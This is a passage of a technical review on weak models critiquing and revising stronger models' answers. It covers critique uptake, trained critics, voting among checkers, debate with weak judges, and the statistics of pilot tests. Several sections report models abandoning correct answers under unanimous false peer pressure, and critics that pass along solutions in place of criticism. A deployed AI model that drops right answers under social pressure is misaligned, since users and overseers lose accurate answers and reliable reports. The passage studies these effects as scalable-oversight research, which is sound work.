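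The conditions also differ in the variety of critiques as well as their quality. When each answer gets its own critique, the strong model reads up to 16 different ones per question, but in the other conditions it reads the same one every time. Using the same critique repeatedly could by itself lower pass@16. The "best" critiques have a different advantage, because selecting them requires the answer key. On a multiple-choice test, a critique that once led to the right answer may simply have named the right option.

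On GPQA Diamond, revision with the "worst" critiques scored slightly lower than no revision, so a second attempt doesn't always help. GPT-4 also lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its own reasoning. If Phi-4 would also lose accuracy when reviewing its own answers to science questions, the weak critiques contributed more there than the table suggests. The evidence supports the whole procedure on IFEval, but without a control in which Phi-4 revises with no critique, it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

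### Training the strong model on critiques that worked

Jin and colleagues also used critiques to train the strong model so that it would no longer need a critic. In each round, the strong model wrote eight answers to every training question, the weak model critiqued them, and the strong model revised its answers. The researchers kept a critique if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a rubric for relevance and usefulness.

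The strong model then acts as both teacher and student, with the critique included only in the teacher's prompt. At each point in the original answer, training moves the student's probabilities for what comes next towards the teacher's. In the opening algebra example, a teacher with "check whether x − 2 can be zero" in its prompt would probably be less likely to divide both sides by x − 2. Training makes the student less likely to do so too, without it seeing the critique.

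Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%, and every later measurement was at least 2.6 points above the starting score. The reasoning experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic, with 129 GPQA questions for training and 121 for testing. Average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67%, and pass@8 rose from 70.25% to 76.86%.

The best average accuracy and the best pass@8 on GPQA came from different rounds, and average accuracy was only 39.26% when pass@8 was highest. Choosing the best round by its score on the test questions also exaggerates the improvement. Across all ten rounds, average accuracy was about 40.5% and pass@8 about 71.1%, gains of 2.3 and 0.8 points. Average accuracy was above its starting level in every round, so the training probably helped a little.

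The filter requires someone to know whether the revised answer is correct. GPQA's answer key provides this, but Jin and colleagues propose the method for tasks that may lack reliable labels. On those tasks, a judge would have to replace the answer key, and a weak judge would bring back the unreliable labels the method is meant to avoid. The filter also doesn't require the original answer to be wrong, so a needless critique of a right answer can pass.

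If correct answers are available, developers can also train the strong model on them directly, so the critiques should be compared with that approach. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports this comparison for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy reached 65.55% when training included corrections that a weaker model wrote with access to the right answers, and 63.75% with ordinary training that rewarded right answers. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the weaker model. Jin and colleagues report no such comparison.

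### Whether the reviser acts on a good critique

A correct critique has no effect if the reviser ignores it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured whether revisers used the critiques they received ("uptake") on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so the critic and reviser were equally capable.

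The study compared two ways of organising the agents. In the pipeline, a planner outlines an approach, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back with a critique. In the group design, three agents discuss one shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission. Both systems could submit up to three answers per problem. After a wrong submission, an evaluator with access to the correct answer gave them a hint, so the final accuracies are higher than they would be without an answer key.

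| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Critique precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Catch rate | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answer changed after a useful critique | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Wrong answer repaired after a useful critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answer kept after a false alarm | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

A larger share of the reviewer's objections were correct in the pipeline, but the pipeline usually kept the wrong answer anyway. Comparing the designs only on the reviewer's precision would have favored the pipeline, even though it made less use of the critiques.

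The repair rate is the uptake multiplied by the share of changed answers that are right. That share was 15.1% in the pipeline and 30.6% in the group. The group was 2.8 times as likely to change the answer and twice as likely to get it right when it did, so its repair rate was 5.6 times as high.

Yang and colleagues also define "useful" loosely, counting any objection to a wrong answer even if it gives a false reason. In one of their examples, the task was to find the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded. The executor answered 1, while the right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰. The reviewer correctly objected that some values above 1 also work, but it proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), which is too small by about 2⁻⁴⁰⁴¹. The pipeline still submitted 1. If the executor had copied the reviewer's value, this would have counted as uptake but not as a repair.

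Low uptake also protects right answers. After false alarms, the pipeline broke 7.9% of right answers and the group 29.2%. R/B was therefore about 0.65 for the pipeline and 0.98 for the group, so neither was more likely to repair a flagged wrong answer than to break a flagged right one. If these rates held with the critic from the start of this section, revision would lower accuracy whenever the generator was more than about 66% accurate in the pipeline, or 75% in the group. With a 95% accurate generator, most flags would be false, so high uptake would do more harm than low uptake. The pipeline would lose 1.3 percentage points of accuracy and the group 4.7.

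### Attempts to raise uptake

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. One required the executor to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point. The other placed the critique beside the current answer in the executor's working context instead of in a separate advice field.

| Version | Final accuracy | Answer changed after a useful critique | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
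| Required acknowledgement | 82.5% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Critique beside the answer | 86.3% | 24.7% | 4.4% |
| Group | 89.2% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

(The paper also gives slightly lower uptake figures for the two changed versions, 17.5% and 22.7%.)

Requiring an acknowledgement backfired, perhaps because the executor could satisfy the instruction with a sentence and keep its answer. The other change, presenting critiques more directly, led to higher uptake than the acknowledgement version but lower uptake than the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that more direct presentation improves uptake, but higher uptake can't explain the 1.1-point gain in accuracy over the original pipeline. A third version, which delivered critiques in the original way but allowed more rounds of revision, also reached 86.3%.

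These experiments therefore don't show that uptake caused the group's advantage, and Yang and colleagues call their evidence directional rather than causal. The two designs also differ in their prompts, number of rounds, shared memory and approval rules. The group's rules let an agent that rejects an answer propose a replacement, which makes a change more likely however the model assesses the critique. Over a whole attempt, fixes minus regressions came to 5.8 points for the pipeline and 6.7 for the group, a small difference given the large gap in their uptake.

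A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, shows even more clearly that higher uptake of critiques doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On 835 problems, useful critiques changed the answer 9.2% of the time in the pipeline and 74.2% in the group, but the pipeline's final accuracy was higher (65.6% against 58.7%).

Uptake is still worth measuring because it helps show why a good critic isn't improving answers. If the reviser rarely changes its answer after a correct critique, improving the critic further may achieve little. But a strong reviser has more reason to be sceptical of a weaker critic, so low uptake isn't necessarily a fault.

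### When the reviser is too easily persuaded

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how readily models abandon right answers under pressure. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. The peers were scripts rather than models, so there is no capability gap to report.

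In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong answer.

| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned (peers unanimously wrong) | 15.6% | 62.9% |
| Wrong answers corrected (peers unanimously right) | 32.7% | 51.5% |

The rate of harmful changes rose by 47.3 points when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, compared with a rise of only 18.8 points in helpful changes when they unanimously gave the right one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They acknowledge that the questions a model got wrong are probably harder, and that an unexplained answer may create doubt without helping the model solve the problem.

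The choice of baseline also exaggerates the asymmetry. The mixed peers favour the right answer by three votes to one over any other option, so they already encourage helpful changes and discourage harmful ones. The difference between 62.9% and 51.5% is much smaller, and it varies by model. With unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

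The models also changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure, which gave the models no information to act on. Llama-3.1-8B changed 44.0%, more than the 39.4% it changed when three peers gave the right answer and three a wrong one. Some revisions that seem to respond to peers may therefore reflect a general tendency to change an answer when asked again.

Qu and colleagues tried two common remedies. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the share of right answers abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 52.7% to 32.5%. (These baselines differ slightly from those in the table.) Asking them to reflect before a final decision lowered the two rates to 41.2% and 33.4%. With unanimous peers standing in for a critic, R/B was 0.82 without a remedy, 0.89 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.81 with reflection. The remedies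 mostly made the models less likely to change their answers, and hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

How a prompt describes the critic may also matter. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%, and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected. Introducing a weaker critic as an expert reviewer might therefore make the stronger model more likely to accept its false alarms.

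These were small models by current standards, and the peers gave no reasons. Reasons give a strong reviser something to check, though a false reason can also be persuasive. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) put false statements into questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. Even when explicitly told to correct such statements, the models did so in only 48.25% of cases. A reviser that knows the right answer may therefore still accept a false critique.

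### Controls for a critique-and-revise test

A dummy critique, described earlier, is one way to measure what a real critique contributes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) sets out four conditions for writing tasks, all with the same reviser and initial answers.

| What the reviser receives | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer, with no critique | The effect of a second attempt |
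| The same general critique for every answer | The effect of being told to look for faults |
| A critique written for another question's answer | The effect of a critique's style and apparent detail |
| The critique written for this answer | All of these, plus the critique's specific content |

The comparison also needs the original answers as a baseline, because another attempt can make an answer worse. It should include every revised answer, since discarding failed revisions would hide those cases.

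*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) illustrates how much the first two controls can matter. A model planted errors in answers and wrote short replies imitating a user. Gemini 3 Flash addressed 81.7% of the errors without feedback, 84.9% after a bare "Wrong" or similar reply, and 90.9% after a reply that pointed to the problem. Without those controls, a reader might have attributed the full 90.9% to the feedback. In one of the four groups of results, the bare reply did 5.2 points worse than no feedback. The replies were written to match known errors, so a weaker critic's feedback would probably help less. All the answers were faulty, so the figures don't measure regressions.

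A critique from another question is the strictest control for style, but it may confuse the reviser and lower its accuracy. Revision with the real critique would then be more accurate even if that critique contributed nothing, so it should also be more accurate than revision without a critique. The random critiques that Jin and colleagues used can't replace critiques from another question, because they came from other attempts at the same question and may still have been relevant.

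A critique can also help merely because it includes the weaker model's answer. Giving the reviser that answer without the critique tests for this. *CritICL* (2026) uses a related control in a system that gives a strong model critiques of mistakes a weaker model made on similar questions. The system worked better when it showed the wrong answers with matched critiques than when it showed the wrong answers alone, used general critiques, or mismatched the types of mistake.

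If the real critique beats the controls, a tester can then vary its presentation to study how that affects the stronger model's use of it. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does this for translation by changing the tone, format or amount of detail while keeping the main issue and recommendation the same.

These comparisons need to include both right and wrong answers, and they need enough questions. Suppose two conditions differ in correctness on 10% of questions, and the one with the real critique scores 1.5 points higher overall, which is about the size of Phi-4's single-chain gain on GPQA Diamond. A test would need roughly 3,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, but GPQA Diamond has 198.

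## Training and combining weaker critics

Most of the weaker critics so far were prompted rather than trained. Training a small model to criticise is hard because there is no reference answer for a critique, and two quite different critiques of the same program may both be useful. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by rewarding a small critic for the quality of the revised answer rather than the critique.

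### Rewarding critiques for the revisions they prompt

The critic in RL4F was T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters. GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger, wrote the answers and revised them. The paper compares the two models only by size, so the capability gap is unknown. The critic first learned to imitate existing critiques. It then wrote new ones, GPT-3 revised its answers in response, and a program scored each revision by its similarity to a reference answer. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that led to higher scores, while GPT-3 stayed unchanged.

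One task was to sort words alphabetically. The reward was 1 − d/m, where d is the number of words one must add, remove or replace to turn the revised list into the correct one, and m is the length of the longer of the two lists. A revision that leaves out one of four words therefore earns 0.75.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its own. Critiques from a critic trained only by imitation cut this to 38.9%, probably because the critic had studied errors inserted by a program, which differed from the errors GPT-3 made. Adding reinforcement learning to the critic's training raised GPT-3's accuracy to 66.1%, but a fixed instruction to "Improve the answer" achieved 65.9%, a difference of about two lists in a test set of 1,000. Accurate critiques raised accuracy to 75.9%, so GPT-3 could use good feedback. The trained critic helped more with planning everyday tasks, though human critiques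 were still far better.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to code and called their method CTRL. The critic, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first learned from critiques written with access to test results. It then wrote several critiques of each program, and the generator produced one revision per critique. A revision earned 1 if it passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Each critique's score was

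(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If only one of four critiques leads to a working program, that critique scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, the group provides no training signal. After training, the critic no longer needs test results and reads only the problem and the program.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics critic from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critiqued each step of a solution, then critiqued its own critique, and finally merged the two. The team kept only solutions for which every verdict matched the human labels. They trained the small model to imitate about 4,500 of these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for identifying the first wrong step or correctly accepting the whole solution. The reward did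 not depend on whether a critique led to a successful revision.

The table shows what happened when stronger models revised their answers using these critics' feedback. The changes are shares of all questions.

| Critic | Generator and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o, CodeContests | 3.52% | 3.88% | 20.61% → 20.24% |
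| CTRL, one round | GPT-4o, CodeContests | 4.97% | 2.55% | 20.61% → 23.03% |
| CTRL, five rounds | GPT-4o, CodeContests | 7.88% | 3.03% | 20.61% → 25.45% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 1.60% | 2.40% | 77.00% → 76.20% |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 7.00% | 2.00% | 77.00% → 82.00% |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 5.00% | 1.67% | 11.67% → 15.00% |

Training turned both critics from slightly harmful to helpful. But CTRL's success depends heavily on how often GPT-4o fails at these competition problems. In one round, GPT-4o fixed 6.3% of its wrong programs and broke 12.4% of its right ones. At those rates, CTRL's critic would lower the accuracy of any generator that was right more than about 34% of the time. The rates would probably be better on easier problems, but the gain was small on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77.67%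 to 77.83%.

CodeContests is also the only one of the three programming tests on which the critic, Qwen2.5-Coder, was clearly weaker than GPT-4o. It solved 7.88% of the problems alone, 12.7 points less than GPT-4o. On the other two tests, the models scored within two points of each other. Training didn't help on every test. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.0 points, while the trained one raised it by only 1.1.

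DeepCritic's results on MATH500 are more encouraging. The generator fixed 35 of its 115 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 385 right ones. At those rates, revision would raise the accuracy of any generator that starts below about 92%. But the critic's base model solved 74.0% of these problems alone, only three points fewer than the generator, so the gap in ability was much smaller than their sizes (7 billion and 72 billion parameters) suggest. On AIME, the generator improved from seven correct answers out of 60 to nine.

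Neither study reports how well these generators revise without a critique. GPT-4o reached 20.97% on CodeContests after critiquing itself, so a second attempt alone probably explains little of CTRL's gain. DeepCritic compares its trained critic only with the untrained one, which may have sent different answers back for revision.

In CTRL, reinforcement learning seems to have helped more by preventing regressions than by adding fixes. When Qwen2.5-Coder revised its own programs using feedback from the critic trained only by imitation, it produced fixes on 3.52% of problems and regressions on 3.03%. After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 4.73% and 0.85%.

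Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with access to test results. They concluded that critics less capable than their generators typically do harm, but their figures don't support this. In the three pairings with a smaller critic, the number of solved problems changed by −9%, 0% and +30%. The percentages suggest that each generator solved only about ten problems, so these may be a loss of one problem, no change and a gain of three.

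### A critic that solves the problem instead

DeepCritic's strongest competitor was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length. With its critiques, the 72-billion-parameter generator reached 83.4% on MATH500, a higher score than with DeepCritic's. Yang and colleagues list this result separately because they had told the model to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end of the solution and worked out the correct answer, which the generator could then copy.

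DeepCritic sometimes does the same. In the paper's example, a solution gives 3 as the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. DeepCritic's critique gives the correct remainder, 1, and explains that 2⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, so 2⁸ does too. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

The training rewards don't rule it out. A CTRL critique that contained a complete working program could receive the maximum reward. DeepCritic's reward, like the location scores described earlier, does not depend on the explanation.

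A critic can simply give the answer if the goal is only to get more right answers. But if it helps only by solving the question, its contribution is limited to the headroom, and choosing between two independent answers may work better than revision. To check whether the critic is acting as a second solver, a tester can have it answer every question alone. It probably is if the improvements are concentrated on questions it solves. A more direct test would be to remove final answers from the critiques and repeat the revision.

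### Training a small model to rewrite

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to rewrite answers rather than critique them. For the training data, GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators improved original answers, leaving an answer unchanged if it was already helpful, harmless and honest. The small models learned first to copy answers and then to correct them.

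The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%. GPT-4 was much stronger than the reviser, so these figures look remarkable, but they measure preference rather than accuracy. GPT-4 and human raters compared each original answer with the rewritten one, and the gain was

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws).

With no draws, a gain of 17.5% means raters preferred the rewritten answer about 59% of the time. GPT-4 had also written some of the training corrections, so as a judge it may have favoured rewrites that resembled its own.

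On tests with known answers, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed after the same Aligner rewrote its responses. Scores rose by 0.11% on mathematics problems, 0.72% on academic and professional knowledge questions and 1.89% on a small set of programming tasks. They fell by 1.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Llama2-7B-Chat, a much weaker generator, gained 12.83% on the mathematics problems. Aligner may therefore be able to make a strong model's answers kinder or safer even if it cannot detect whether they are correct.

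GPT-4 also improved its own answers by critiquing and revising them, with gains of 26.6% in helpfulness and 15.3% in harmlessness. The small reviser produced a larger gain in harmlessness but a smaller one in helpfulness.

The later *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects text during generation, one sentence at a time. A small model copies good sentences and rewrites bad ones, and the generator continues from the corrected text. This is meant to draw more on the generator's knowledge and rely less on the small model's ability, but the generator might also build on a mistake the small model introduced.

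In later tests of 48 pairs, Zhang and Shrestha found that weaker revisers lowered accuracy on average, but their models had not been specially trained in when to copy. Whether such training would have prevented the losses is still unknown.

### Combining several weak checkers

Several weak checkers can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three critics each catch 60% of wrong answers and falsely flag 20% of right ones, and the system rejects an answer if at least two object. If each flags an answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two flag it is

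3p²(1 − p) + p³.

This gives a catch rate of 64.8% and a false-alarm rate of 10.4%. The table shows how much depends on independence.

| Checkers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision with a 95% accurate generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Three that err independently | 64.8% | 10.4% | 25% |
| Two that always agree and one independent | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Three that always agree | 60% | 20% | 14% |

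If two of the three critics always agree, they decide every vote. Two copies of one model plus a different model are then no better than the first model alone.

A majority vote also lowers the catch rate if each critic catches less than half of the errors. As reported in an earlier section, Qwen2.5-72B caught 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors. Three independent critics with that catch rate would catch 8% by majority vote. Rejecting an answer whenever any of them objects would catch 43%, but if each had a false-alarm rate of 2%, the combined false-alarm rate would be about 6%.

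Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for independent checkers. Yang and colleagues took majority votes over eight critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of school mathematics solutions, the share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 86.0% with one critique to 89.8% with eight. A majority vote over eight independent critiques with the same accuracy would have accepted at least 98%, so the model must often have rejected the same correct solutions repeatedly. The share of incorrect solutions in which it found the first error rose only from 33.4% to 34.9%. These figures don't show how the critic's ability compares with that of the models that generated the solutions.

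*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) tries to make the checkers more varied by asking each to examine a different aspect of an answer. The system selects the candidate answer with the most approvals. The method requires no training, but checkers with different instructions may still make the same mistakes, especially if they are all the same model.

When checkers vote equally, poor ones have as much influence as good ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) describes Weaver, a system that weights checkers by their estimated reliability. Weaver estimates reliability largely from how the checkers agree and disagree, which reduces the need for labelled answers.

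A simplified calculation shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three checkers are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, and err independently. Let b be twice a checker's accuracy minus one, so the three values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. For checkers i and j,

2 × (share of answers on which they agree) − 1 = bᵢbⱼ.

The pairs agree on 62%, 56% and 54% of answers, so the products of their b values are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The best checker's b is then √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, so its accuracy is 80%. If all the checkers are better than chance, their accuracies can be estimated this way without an answer key.

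The method can fail badly when checkers share mistakes. Suppose the second and third checkers are copies of one model that is 60% accurate. They agree with each other on every answer and with the best checker on 56%. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 56% for the best checker and 100% for each copy, so the worst model would get nearly all the weight. Testing the checkers on a few hundred labelled answers, or measuring the overlap in their errors directly, would reveal the problem.

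### Giving a weak judge a stronger model's critique

A stronger model can write the critique when a weaker model is the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tests this on programming problems and ARC puzzles. The stronger model answers the question, and a second instance of it acts as critic and decides whether it agrees with the answer. Both argue their positions over two rounds, and then a weaker model judges the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model argues for its answer without a critic.

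The study measures judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for wrong answers and another for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, and the score for right answers is calculated the same way. For the first section's table of 100 answers, the scores are 61% for wrong answers and 88% for right ones, so macro-F1 is 75%. A judge that approved all 100 answers would judge 80% of them correctly but have a macro-F1 of only 44%.

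The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked something out for itself when it reached a correct verdict, first under consultancy and then in a debate.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Accuracy alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
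| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. The range for the first pair covers two prompts. The simpler one improved the judge's results under consultancy and halved the benefit of debate. The capability gap doesn't explain the pattern, since it was nearly the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points), which benefited, and the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points), which showed no detectable benefit.

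In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later arguments left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single critique would get nearly the same result with less computation.

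The study proposes that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had essentially no advantage over the judge's baseline, which is the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the question and the answer. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

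The other proposed condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge checked much less on its own when a critic was present. The evidence for this condition is weaker because the critic also had no advantage in the pairings where checking declined, so even a careful judge might have gained nothing from it. Separating the two conditions would require a pairing in which the critic is clearly better but the judge doesn't check its claims.

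In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so someone who trusted the stronger critic could use its verdict directly and get about the same accuracy. A weak judge is more useful when nobody fully trusts the critic, but these experiments didn't test critics that were trying to mislead.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) had found smaller benefits. It covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and debate had little or no advantage over consultancy when the judge could see all the relevant information. One possible reason is that one debater had to oppose the other, even in "open" debates, where the first debater chose its position. A critic that must oppose a right answer will produce false objections, whereas the critics in the newer study were free to agree. The tasks, models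 and judges also differed, and the newer study doesn't claim to explain the discrepancy.

It also warns that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A measure unrelated to the benefit of debate would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The researchers also considered other measures, including the judge's own ability, and considering several makes a chance match more likely. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so the critic's advantage may partly reflect general ability.

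### Which remedies need known answers

The trained critics were all tested on tasks with reference answers, and most of them also needed such answers for training.

| Remedy | What training requires | Whether it needs known answers |
|---|---|---|
| RL4F | Example critiques and reference answers | Yes |
| CTRL | Unit tests for 18,820 programming problems | Yes |
| DeepCritic | Human labels for each step, or known final answers | Yes |
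| Aligner | Better versions of answers, from people or stronger models | No, but someone must judge which version is better |
| Majority vote | Nothing | No |
| Stronger model's critique | Nothing | No |

DeepCritic can replace some human labels with automatic ones. A model continues a faulty solution several times from each step, and the first step after which every continuation fails is labelled as the error. On six sets of solutions, a critic trained this way had an average score (the harmonic mean used for ProcessBench) of 63.5, compared with 67.1 for one trained on human labels and 34.1 for the untrained model. The method saves a lot of labelling, but it still requires a known final answer to determine which continuations fail.

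A research proposal or a piece of policy advice may have no such answer. A developer could use a judge's opinion as the reward instead, but the critic would then learn to satisfy the judge. Suppose the judge catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A critique that leads to a right revision is rewarded 80% of the time, and one that leads to a wrong revision is rewarded 40% of the time. Good critiques are still rewarded more often on average, but if the judge always misses the same kinds of error, training will also reward critiques that lead to those errors. Filtering critiques to train the strong model, as Jin and colleagues do, has the same problem.

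Another option is to train the critic on tasks with known answers, then use it on tasks without them. CTRL offers some evidence that the skill transfers. After training only on code, its critic identified the better of two GPT-4o answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, compared with 50% for random guessing. JudgeBench also covers knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the result shows transfer between subjects. But all its questions have known answers, so it doesn't show transfer to questions that nobody can grade.

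Even methods that need no training need labelled answers to test whether they work. A majority vote can run without known answers, but the vote alone doesn't show whether the checkers all miss the same errors. Labelled answers are also needed to find out whether a stronger model used as a critic is better than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends measuring this on the intended task before deployment, and treats the benefit for open-ended work as an untested hypothesis. If nobody can label even a sample of answers, none of these remedies comes with a way to confirm that it is working.

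## Running a pilot and deciding what to do with a flag

A team that knows a critic's catch rate and false-alarm rate still has to decide how to use the critic's flags. Published studies test the options on different models and questions, so they can't show which one suits a particular generator and critic. A pilot can show this if it tries all the options on the same answers.

The team draws a sample of real questions, has the generator answer each once, and saves the answers. The critic reads every saved answer, and the team compares four ways of using the critic.

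| Use of the critic | What happens to the answer | What to record besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Stays as it is | Nothing |
| Let it rewrite | The critic returns its own version | Fixes, regressions, cost |
| Pass its critique to the generator | The generator revises flagged answers | Fixes, regressions, uptake, cost |
| Send flags to a stronger check | A person, tool or stronger model examines flagged answers | Errors confirmed, time per flag |

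The team labels the original and changed answers, ideally without knowing which option produced them. It should also decide beforehand whether to correct or withhold an answer with a confirmed error. In Zhang and Shrestha's tests, a fifth option, choosing between two independent answers, did better than rewriting.

Xiang and colleagues compare the cost per net fix, which is the extra spending divided by the number of fixes minus regressions. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $1.40 per net fix when it revised GPT-5.5's drafts, and GPT-5.5 cost about $0.95 when it revised its own. When GPT-5.5, the weaker model, revised Opus's drafts, regressions outnumbered fixes, so there is no cost per net fix to report.

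### Why the comparison must be paired

In a paired comparison, the team checks each answer against its revised version. Suppose a generator gets 450 of 500 questions right, and the critic's rewrites fix 10 wrong answers but make 25 right answers wrong.

| | Right after rewriting | Wrong after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 425 | 25 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 40 |

The 465 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong don't show whether rewriting helps or harms. The exact McNemar test uses only the other 35. If a fix and a regression were equally likely, the number of fixes would behave like the number of heads in 35 coin tosses. The chance of 10 or fewer is

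P(X ≤ 10) = [C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,10)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.0083,

where C(35,k) is the number of ways to get k heads. Doubling this allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction and gives p ≈ 0.017, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy fell by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 5.3.

Now suppose the team had tested the original answers on 500 questions and the rewrites on a different 500, with the same accuracies of 90% and 87%. The interval would run from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1, because one set of questions might have been harder.

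A pilot with four options involves several comparisons, and each is another chance for a fluke. GPT-5.5's 3 fixes and 13 regressions on Opus's drafts gave p = 0.021, which rose to 0.046 when Xiang and colleagues corrected for their other comparisons. It helps to name the main comparison before running the pilot.

Xiang and colleagues also kept only the tasks on which every arrangement produced a valid program. This keeps the pairs complete but leaves out timeouts and unreadable outputs, which a pilot meant to predict performance in use should count as failures.

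### What 100 answers can show

A generator that is 95% accurate makes about 5 errors in 100 answers. If rewriting fixes 2 of them and breaks 4 of the 95 right answers, only 6 answers have changed between right and wrong, and the exact test gives p = 0.69. The estimated loss in accuracy is 2 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.8 to a gain of 2.8, so rewriting might more than double the number of errors or remove more than half of them.

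This pilot has only five errors to fix, so even a perfect reviser could not show a statistically significant improvement at the usual 5% level. If it fixed all five and broke nothing, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

If rewriting really fixes 2% of all answers and breaks 4%, the team needs about 1,200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the net loss in accuracy. Adding more wrong answers to the sample improves the estimate of the fix rate, but most of the uncertainty about overall accuracy comes from the regression rate, because 95% of the answers in use are right.

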